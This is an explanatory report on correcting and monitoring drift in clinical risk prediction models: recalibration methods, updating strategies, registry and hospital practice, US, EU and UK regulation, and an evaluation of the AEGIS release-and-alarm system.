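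If the local resistance rate is higher because the hospital admits more high-risk patients, a correct model already predicts more resistance there, so the formula counts the difference twice. A hospital can avoid this by running the model on its own patients and choosing the intercept that makes the predictions add up to the known number of events. If only the patient mix has changed, the predictions already match that number and the intercept doesn't change. But the known rate has to describe the same kind of patient, and an antibiogram may include many patients for whom doctors would not use the model.

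Cardiovascular models often use a similar correction. Many calculate risk as

risk = 1 − S^exp(b × (x − average x))

where S is the probability that an average person remains free of cardiovascular disease for ten years, x stands for the risk factors and b for their weights. *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* describes replacing S and the average risk factors with figures for the target population while keeping b. If S is 90%, a person with twice the average hazard has a risk of 19%. If S is 95% locally, the risk is about 10%. The review justifies this by the fact that the relative effects of established risk factors are generally similar across populations. The same correction would have left errors in heart surgery, where the weights of some risk factors changed.

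Developers can also use summary figures during training. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) weights training patients so that, as a group, they resemble the broader population described in published meta-analyses. This method needs no individual records from the new hospital, but it needs the original training data, which hospitals that buy a model rarely have.

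### Adding a slope

Logistic recalibration, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, estimates a slope as well:

logit(new p) = a + b × logit(p)

Machine-learning papers usually call this Platt scaling, although some software fits the curve to the model's raw score instead of its log-odds. The slope corrects predictions that are not extreme enough or too extreme, which is often a result of overfitting. It can't correct a calibration curve that bends in several places, such as one with underestimates in the middle and overestimates at both ends.

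The standard error of the slope equals the standard error of the intercept correction divided by the standard deviation of the patients' predicted log-odds, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). If that standard deviation is 1, 500 patients at about 20% risk give a standard error of 0.11. If a weak model gives patients such similar predictions that the standard deviation is only 0.4, the standard error rises to 0.28. A hospital would then need about six times as many patients to correct the slope as precisely.

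Temperature scaling, which is common for neural networks, estimates only the slope:

logit(new p) = logit(p) / T

Temperature scaling with a temperature T above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%, which suits a network that is overconfident in both directions. It can't correct prevalence shift, which moves all log-odds in the same direction. If the disease has become more common, all the predictions are too low, but a temperature above 1 raises only those below 50% and lowers those above it.

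### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the recalibrated risk never falls as the original prediction rises. It sorts patients by predicted risk, and where the observed frequency falls from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and assigns their average frequency to everyone in them. It repeats this until the observed frequency no longer falls anywhere.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events | Observed frequency | After isotonic regression |
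|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 10% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 27.5% |

The method can fit a bent calibration curve, but it can also fit random variation. In this example, it gives patients with original predictions of 20% and 40% the same recalibrated risk because of a difference of one event.

*Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* compared both methods on three tree-based models for antibiotic resistance. It estimated the corrections on the development data and tested them on 259 later admissions, though the split by time was approximate. The table gives the calibration slopes.

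| Model | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 2.41 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| CatBoost | 1.46 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling despite the two poor slopes. The slopes may be poor because isotonic regression assigns a risk of 0% to the lowest group if nobody in it had an event, and 100% to the highest group if everyone did. A few such predictions hardly affect the ECE, but their log-odds are infinite, so software has to replace them with slightly less extreme values before it can calculate a slope.

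Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling in *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, which used 1,638 people to estimate the corrections and 2,808 to test them. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of an XGBoost model from 0.0145 to 0.0123, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.0238. The model was already almost perfectly calibrated. If Platt scaling's logistic curve was fitted to probabilities instead of log-odds, no slope and intercept could have left the predictions unchanged. All the data came from one random split, so the comparison does not involve drift.

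Recalibration that works well on the development data may not work on external data. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* presents a model to predict which children will have a ureter blocked by stone fragments after shock-wave treatment. The researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression in two ways each. One isotonic version had the best calibration slope in internal validation (1.01) but the worst on external data (0.66), slightly worse than the uncorrected model's 0.71.

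### Errors that one curve can't repair

Correcting the intercept, rescaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling all keep patients in the same order of predicted risk, so they don't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two patients, but it can give them equal risks, which can change the AUROC. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, a study of brain tumours, isotonic regression lowered the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.871. If a new scanner has made the model worse at ranking patients, none of these methods can restore the original ranking.

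Methods that adjust only the predicted risk also treat any two patients with the same prediction alike, so they can't repair errors that differ between patient groups. A hospital can fit a correction for each group or use multicalibration, but each group must then meet the data requirement. If 500 patients each have a 20% risk, an intercept correction for a group of 25 of them has a standard error of 0.5.

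Small hospitals may have too few patients for even one calibration curve. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines this problem at two satellite hospitals in mostly rural parts of Tennessee, using LACE+, a score that predicts readmission or death after discharge. It argues that data augmentation, or adding records to the local sample, can help.

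### Refitting the whole model

When the effects of individual risk factors have changed, a hospital can keep the model's predictors and re-estimate all the coefficients. This can improve discrimination (how well the model ranks patients by risk) as well as calibration. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* recommends re-estimation when discrimination is poor, but notes that when discrimination is good, simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much.

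Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, showed that refitting can perform badly when there are few events. They built a logistic regression for death within a year of a lung transplant, using 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009. They updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients, 10,948 in total. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, and each quarter had about 60 deaths. The closed test in the table is a series of statistical tests used to choose between no update, the two kinds of recalibration and a refit.

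| Strategy | Coefficients estimated | Slope, one quarter of data | AUROC | Slope, eight quarters of data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.76 | 0.605 | 0.80 | 0.608 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.77 | 0.601 | 0.92 | 0.607 |
| Closed test | 0 to 15 | 0.12 | 0.575 | 0.64 | 0.600 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.02 | 0.570 | 0.76 | 0.602 |

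The refitted model had a calibration slope of 0.02, so its predictions were almost meaningless. According to the fitted calibration line, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to a true risk of 13%, and a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of 14%. Sixty deaths were too few to estimate 15 coefficients reliably. The closed test did not prevent this problem, because it chose a refit in five of its 12 updates.

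Intercept correction worked with a single quarter of data because the old model's main fault was overestimating average risk. When it predicted a risk of 18%, the true risk was about 12%. Correcting the slope as well helped little with one quarter of data, as the standard error for a weak model would suggest. With two quarters, correcting both gave a slope of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the intercept correction alone. With four quarters the slope was 0.91, about as good as with eight. Schnellinger and colleagues found that recalibration gave the most consistent results over time. Their test was optimistic in updating the model with more recent patients than a real transplant programme could have used, because one-year deaths take a year to count.

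### Choosing the smallest adequate update

A hospital could instead use a statistical test to choose how much of the model to update, provided that the test accounts for the small sample. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that weighs the accuracy of each possible update against its simplicity and works for machine-learning models as well as regressions. In simulations, it usually recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the effects of the predictors had changed. In data from Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, it sometimes recommended a simpler update for small samples than later results would have justified.

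The same group then compared this test with never updating and with refitting every year (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*). Following the test mostly meant occasional recalibration, and it kept predictions better calibrated than either alternative. Logistic regressions, a random forest and a neural network needed different updates at different times, so one schedule would not have suited them all.

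*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach in a larger study, covering 90,295 VA procedures from 2013 to 2019. The model predicts the risk of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart.

| Strategy | Updates | O:E (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) |
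| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |
| Update when monitoring finds a problem | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) |

Fewer and smaller updates gave the better average calibration. The VA uses the model to judge hospitals, and because the original model overestimated risk, most of the 18 VA regions appeared to have fewer kidney injuries than expected. With either updating strategy, 16 regions performed as expected and two did increasingly badly. An overall O:E near 1 doesn't rule out errors at high or low risks, but here the aim was to compare totals.

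A hospital also needs a rule for deciding when recalibration has failed. The 2026 simulation study corrects the model's intercept and slope if a first test finds miscalibration, then flags the model if a second test still finds some. A flagged model may need to be refitted.

### Continual updating

Periodic updates always lag behind the present. As *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* points out, a model developed during a steady change is calibrated to the middle of its data window. If the O:E of an unchanged model falls by 7% a year, as EuroSCORE's did, a model based on the last five years starts out with an O:E of about 0.83.

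Continual updating reduces the lag by adjusting the model whenever new outcomes arrive. One version gives older data less weight, for example λ^k for data k months old. A small λ reduces the weight of old data quickly, which keeps the model current but effectively leaves fewer patients to learn from. This hypothetical example shows the effect of λ on an intercept correction when patients have a risk of about 20% and the true odds fall by 7% a year.

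| | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the data | 19 months | 4 months |
| Error from outdated data (log-odds) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Standard error with 100 patients a month | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Standard error with 10 patients a month | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The larger hospital does better by discounting old data quickly, and the smaller one by discounting it slowly. If nothing is changing, discounting old data only adds noise, which may be why continual updating made calibration worse in simulations with a constant event rate.

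To evaluate a continually updated model fairly, researchers test the current version on new patients before using those patients' data to update it, as set out in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*. Continual updating also has a drawback for clinicians, because an update may change a patient's predicted risk even when the patient's condition has stayed the same.

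### Calibration near the treatment threshold

Standard recalibration optimizes the fit across all patients, so it can leave errors at the risk threshold doctors use to make a decision. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, developed two alternatives that still estimate only an intercept and a slope. They proved that, if higher scores mean higher risk, no recalibration of a model has a greater net benefit than one calibrated exactly at that threshold.

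Their weighted method gives each patient a weight of

exp(−(o − R)² / h)

where R is the treatment threshold, o is the smoothed observed frequency at the patient's score, and h controls how quickly the weight falls. With R at 30% and h at 0.01, a patient at 40% counts about a third as much as one at the threshold. The constrained method first finds the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the old score could achieve. Among the corrections that come within one standard error of it, the method picks the one that fits all patients best.

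In simulations with a threshold of 30%, Mishra and colleagues estimated each correction from 5,000 patients. The table gives the net benefit divided by the prevalence, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Error in the original predictions | Original | Standard | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.524 |
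| Too high near the threshold, too low far from it | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.488 |
| Too high everywhere | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

The new methods helped most when the error near the threshold was in the opposite direction from the error elsewhere. With 500 patients, the weighted method was hardly better than standard recalibration in any of the four cases, and the constrained method gained at most 0.016.

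Mishra and colleagues also recalibrated the pooled cohort equations for 538 Black men in a US study, using a decision threshold of 7.5%, the risk at which guidelines recommended statins. The average predicted risk was 12.5%, but 7.1% of the men had a cardiovascular event. The same measure of net benefit was 0.175 for the original equations. After adjustment for overfitting, it was 0.165 with standard recalibration, 0.211 with the constrained method and 0.295 with the weighted one. Standard recalibration had therefore corrected the average predicted risk without improving decisions.

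For a single threshold, recalibrating the model has the same effect as resetting the threshold. Standard recalibration was equivalent to treating men with an original score above about 13%, and the weighted method to treating those above about 11%. The lower cut-off caught 76% of the men who went on to have an event, compared with 55% for the higher one, but there were only about 38 events, so the difference is about eight men. The 95% interval for the weighted method was 0.01 to 0.58. Across all 4,830 eligible participants, standard recalibration was already close to the best possible result.

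### Outcomes that the model has changed

All of these methods treat recorded outcomes as the truth, and Mishra and colleagues explicitly require them to come from people who did not receive the intervention. A hospital that already acts on the model's predictions has few such outcomes for its high-risk patients, so recalibration may stop the alerts that protected them. In the intensive-care simulation with 130,000 admissions, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

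One partial solution is to estimate an intercept correction only from patients below the alert threshold, whose care the model has not changed. In the earlier example of successful alerts, the 800 patients with a predicted risk of 5% had 40 predicted and 40 observed events, so the correction would be zero and the alerts would continue. This works only if risk has shifted by the same factor for flagged and unflagged patients. With 800 patients, the correction also has a standard error of about 0.16, so the hospital could easily miss a 20% change in the odds.

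## What do hospitals, registries and regulators do about drift in practice?

Most of the evidence on updating comes from researchers who tested it on old records. Few organisations update a model on a schedule while doctors are using it. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* names one exception, the British cardiovascular score QRISK, which is updated every year. By contrast, 13 years passed between the first EuroSCORE and the second. Most updates happen at arbitrary times and depend on funding.

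### QRISK and the software that delivers it

QRISK estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. ClinRisk, the company that owns it, updates it "usually every April", according to NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021). The updates recalibrate the score to the latest general practice records to reflect changes such as less smoking and fewer heart attacks. They also account for changes in the records themselves, such as the additional heart attacks and strokes that the developers found when they linked practice records to hospital records.

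An update helps only if it is installed in the software doctors use. General practitioners (GPs) calculate QRISK in their practice software, and each supplier installs new versions on its own schedule. QRISK3 replaced QRISK2 in 2018, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends QRISK3. But 92% of the scores GPs calculated in 2023/24, about 8 million, still came from QRISK2, the GP magazine Pulse reports in *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. The web version of QRISK2 still available in 2021 dates from 2017, so if practice software contained the same version, its calibration was about six years old by 2023/24.

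The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, wrote that suppliers had not upgraded from QRISK2 to QRISK3, apparently because of concerns about funding and liability. GPs who wanted a QRISK3 score had to type 22 items into a website. In 2025, the QRISK2 calculator temporarily disappeared from EMIS, one of the main software systems. Primary Care IT, which supplies a limited version of QRISK3, says in *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS* that it is now available inside EMIS. The developers have meanwhile published QRISK4. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that its C statistic for women is 0.835, against 0.831 for QRISK3.

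The delay matters most for a small group of patients. In ClinRisk's validation, 10,948 people with a QRISK2 risk of 10% or more (2.4% of that group) fell below 10% with QRISK3, and 11,554 of the rest (0.5%) rose above it. The number at high risk hardly changed, but QRISK3 includes conditions that QRISK2 leaves out. NHS Health Check gives the example of a 58-year-old man with severe mental illness who takes antipsychotic drugs. His risk is 9.1% with QRISK2 and 10.4% with QRISK3.

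### Quarterly recalibration in heart surgery

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS), a US professional body, recalibrates more often. Its registry covers 97% of US heart operations, according to DAIC's *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Launches Next-generation Adult Cardiac Surgery Risk Calculator* (2023). The STS uses risk models to compare hospitals whose patients differ, and every quarter it adjusts the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios so that the ratio for the whole registry is 1.

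Suppose surgery has improved and the national O:E has fallen to 0.80. A hospital with 18 deaths against 20 expected has an unadjusted O:E of 0.90, which looks better than average. The adjustment lowers its expected deaths to 16 and raises its O:E to 1.13, which is worse than average. Without the adjustment, drift would make nearly every hospital look better than it is, as the outdated kidney-injury model did for most regions of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The unadjusted ratio is still useful for comparing today's results with those of the years the model's data came from.

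The society has to use one factor for the whole country. If every hospital recalibrated the model to its own deaths, every ratio would be 1 and the comparison would be worthless. But a surgeon telling a patient the risk of an operation needs a figure that is accurate for that hospital, so the same formula may need a national calibration for audit and a local one for care. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* adds that audits need a standard method of adjusting for case mix, so a model that changes constantly may not suit them.

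Scaling the total can't correct the weights of individual risk factors, so the society also replaces its models from time to time. The 2008 models used data from 2002 to 2006. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons 2018 Adult Cardiac Surgery Risk Models* that the society recalibrated these models periodically, then built entirely new ones because patients, surgical practice and outcomes had changed. In the second part of that work, O'Brien, Feng and colleagues (2018) used operations from July 2011 to June 2014, so even the most recent patients had surgery almost four years before publication, which is one reason to keep recalibrating a new model.

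### What a registry has that a hospital lacks

A registry's most obvious advantage is its size. Suppose it receives records of 50,000 operations a quarter and 3% of the patients die. With 1,500 deaths, chance alone moves the national ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) by about 5% in either direction. A hospital that did 75 of those operations would have about two expected deaths. If two patients die there, the 95% interval for its O:E runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.

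A registry can also compare hospitals. If the O:E falls everywhere, the model is probably out of date, but a fall at one hospital is more likely to have a local cause, such as better care or a change in how staff record risk factors. A hospital with only its own figures can't tell these explanations apart. The STS registry also audits its data, which come from 1,010 participants and cover more than nine million procedures, according to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database*.

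A registry tests the formula on cleaned data, while a hospital runs it on whatever the patient's record contains at that moment. Hospitals therefore have to find faults that a national recalibration would not reveal, such as laboratory results that have started to arrive six hours late or software that still contains an old version of the formula.

### Monitoring inside hospitals

Hospitals do much less of this work routinely. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". Many hospitals adjust a model before they switch it on, as the users of Epic's sepsis model did, but that single adjustment can't reveal later drift.

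Duke Health, a US hospital group, has a formal programme in which a committee reviews each clinical algorithm at set milestones, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on the governance of medical AI (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The programme does not specify automated metrics or a method of detecting drift. People can judge things that a statistical test can't, such as whether fewer deaths than predicted mean that the model has drifted or that its alerts are working. But a committee may not meet for months, so it could be slow to notice a model that goes wrong within weeks.

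Hospitals that have changed or stopped a model have usually done so because of the workload. In London, researchers raised the cut-off of the breast-screening AI because it would have recalled too many women. During the pandemic, an American hospital shut down its sepsis alerts after they surged. Neither decision was based on a measurement of calibration. A model that starts to underestimate risk produces fewer alerts, so staff are less likely to complain. The best evidence for updates triggered by a calibration monitor comes from the VA study of kidney injury, which replayed data from past procedures.

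*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* lists a lack of funding, software, expertise and suitable new data among the reasons why continually updated models are rare in healthcare. Routine records also have more gaps and errors than research data, so a hospital that wants to monitor a model has to pay for data checks as well as for the statistics.

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which manufacturers had included a plan for surveillance after deployment with only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This figure does not show how many hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital may monitor a tool that came without a plan or fail to monitor one that came with a plan.

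### What US rules allow

The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI by June 2026. Manufacturers generally lock the models in these devices when they go on sale, and any later change, including recalibration, needs validation and a regulatory assessment. Under the ordinary procedure, a manufacturer may therefore have to decide whether adjusting a model's intercept justifies a new application.

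In August 2025, the FDA published final guidance on a way around this, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits three things with the device:

- a description of the changes it intends to make
- the protocol it will follow to develop and test them
- an assessment of their effects

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A plan could, for example, let the manufacturer re-estimate a model's intercept every six months from at least 200 events, and release the result only if the O:E on later patients is between 0.9 and 1.1. A change that the manufacturer did not foresee still needs a new assessment. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed system for controlling clinical AI, therefore ties every action to a declared version of the model.

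The guidance is not binding. A plan permits updates but does not require the manufacturer to measure drift, and the FDA does not say which metric should trigger an update or how large an error is acceptable. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes that regulators require calibration to stay within stated bounds, so that systems well inside them could be reviewed less often. No US rule described in these works sets such a bound.

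The FDA's system for reporting harm can't make up for this because it collects reports of adverse events, which concern particular patients or faults. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports about 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, which found that drift cannot be reported because it is not an adverse event. One patient's heart attack can't show that a predicted risk of 10% was wrong. That requires counting outcomes across many patients, and nobody files reports about such counts.

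### What European and British rules require

In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a device after it goes on sale, report serious incidents, and keep collecting evidence on whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the regulation is binding law. But the EU has no equivalent of the US change control plan for medical devices.

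The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including continuous monitoring. Under Article 43(4), changes that a manufacturer has documented in advance do not require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale. It remains unclear which other changes are substantial enough to need one. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to rely mainly on the device regulation.

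Lee (2026) points out that older device rules assumed a product that hardly changes after approval, and distinguishes models that learn continuously from those updated periodically, for example by recalibration. The distinction matters to regulators because someone can inspect each periodic update before release. Neither EU law specifies which metric should trigger an update or what value would be unacceptable, so any limit on calibration error is left to the manufacturer, as in the United States.

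A regulator can become involved in the details of a model's inputs, as happened with QRISK3 in Britain. The score needs seven items that staff do not routinely collect at an NHS Health Check, a check-up for people aged 40 to 74. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Public Health England and ClinRisk agreed on how to use the score at these checks. Staff outside a general practice who can't retrieve the missing items from a patient's record may, for now, calculate a limited score without them.

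Using the limited score is practical, but it is too low for anyone who has one of the omitted conditions, such as severe mental illness, and their estimated risk may rise sharply when the GP's software calculates the full score. NHS Health Check warns that the limited score could widen health inequalities and tells staff to explain that the result may change.

### AEGIS: rules for release and alarm

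Afdideh and colleagues tried to supply the operating rules that regulators do not specify. AEGIS, which they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, retrains a model in rounds and checks each time whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version in use is still safe.

The system keeps three sets of patients. A training set grows with every round. A "golden" set never changes and serves only for testing. A "drifting" set contains the newest patients, who join the training set in the next round. In a test on sepsis, AEGIS checked each new version in this order:

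1. Reject it if its sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the newest patients differ moderately from earlier ones, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
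4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the version in use does badly on the newest patients, does clearly worse on them than on the golden set, or if its inputs shift extremely. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one in the same round. The most serious result is when it rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the old one, because the hospital then has no safe version to use.

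AEGIS measures shifts in the inputs with a drift score, the share of monitored features whose distribution has changed significantly. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 triggers extra monitoring, and a score above 0.90 triggers an alarm. Afdideh and colleagues tested the rules on 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, of whom 4,067 formed the golden set. From round 6 on, they used data from a second hospital or deliberately altered the data.

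| Round | Newest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same hospital | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0 | Approve |
| 5 | Same hospital | 0.753 | 0.929 | 0.924 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.41 | Approve with monitoring |
| 7 | Clean, but second-hospital data in training | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0 | Clinical review |
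| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted data | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues designed the later rounds to trigger particular results, so the table shows that the software follows its rules. They acknowledge that this is not evidence that the rules protect patients, and they call all the limits illustrative. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay, including the time after sepsis began, so it could not have served as an early warning.

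Two of the results are hard to defend. Round 7 went to clinicians because sensitivity had fallen by 0.021, but round 8 was approved even though sensitivity had fallen by 0.026. A simpler version of the rules would have sent round 8 to clinicians too, but the full system deferred that check when it raised the alarm. The bands for the drift score also have a gap, so a score of 0.80 triggers neither extra monitoring nor an alarm.

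### What AEGIS can miss

In round 10, the model missed 57% of sepsis cases, but its AUROC was still 0.912. It ranked patients almost as well as before, so the main problem was the cut-off, and changing it would probably have restored most of the lost sensitivity. A monitor that tracked only the AUROC would not have flagged this version.

AEGIS would also let a badly calibrated model through. It tracks the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome), which reflects both calibration and discrimination, but the rules above don't use it. If a prevalence shift raised the share of patients with sepsis from 10% to 20%, the predicted risks would be too low, but sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, so none of the performance checks would fail. The system also sets a minimum of 90% for the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients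 who don't have sepsis). With the sensitivity and specificity of round 0, that value would fall from 97% to 93% and still pass.

The drift score would hardly change either. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions of each feature. With 34 features and 500 new patients, that gap must be at least about 8.5 percentage points to count as drift. When prevalence doubles, sick patients replace healthy ones in only a tenth of the sample, so the gap could get that large only in a feature on which sick and healthy patients barely overlap.

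The score also depends on how many patients the hospital tests. Afdideh and colleagues compared the two hospitals' patients repeatedly, in batches of different sizes and without artificial changes.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score for the second hospital | Batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

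Drift scores for batches from the original hospital never crossed 0.30, so there were no false alarms. But the same difference between hospitals produced a score of 0.04 or 0.54, depending on the number of patients. A small hospital could therefore miss a large shift, while a very large one could exceed the limit because of a trivial shift. No batch from the second hospital reached 0.90, so the drift score alone would not have set off the alarm when the model was moved to another hospital.

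In a second test, the unchanging golden set may also have led AEGIS to reject versions that suited current patients better. AEGIS governed a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, and each version's score was the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Version 7 scored 0.742 on the golden set. AEGIS rejected the next five versions because they scored between 0.698 and 0.723. Four of those five also had results on new scans, where they scored 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.89 for version 7. The batches of new scans differed, so this comparison is rough.

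A tolerance would allow such updates, but it could also let small declines add up. AEGIS compares each version with the last approved one, so with a tolerance slightly above 0.019, all five versions would have passed and the score could have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698.

A calibration check would worsen the conflict. EuroSCORE's O:E roughly halved between 2001 and 2011, so a version recalibrated to the 2011 patients would have an O:E of about 2 on a golden set from 2001. A strict rule would reject that version even though it fits the newer patients better. A hospital that adds a calibration rule to a system like AEGIS therefore has to test the model on recent patients and wait for their outcomes.
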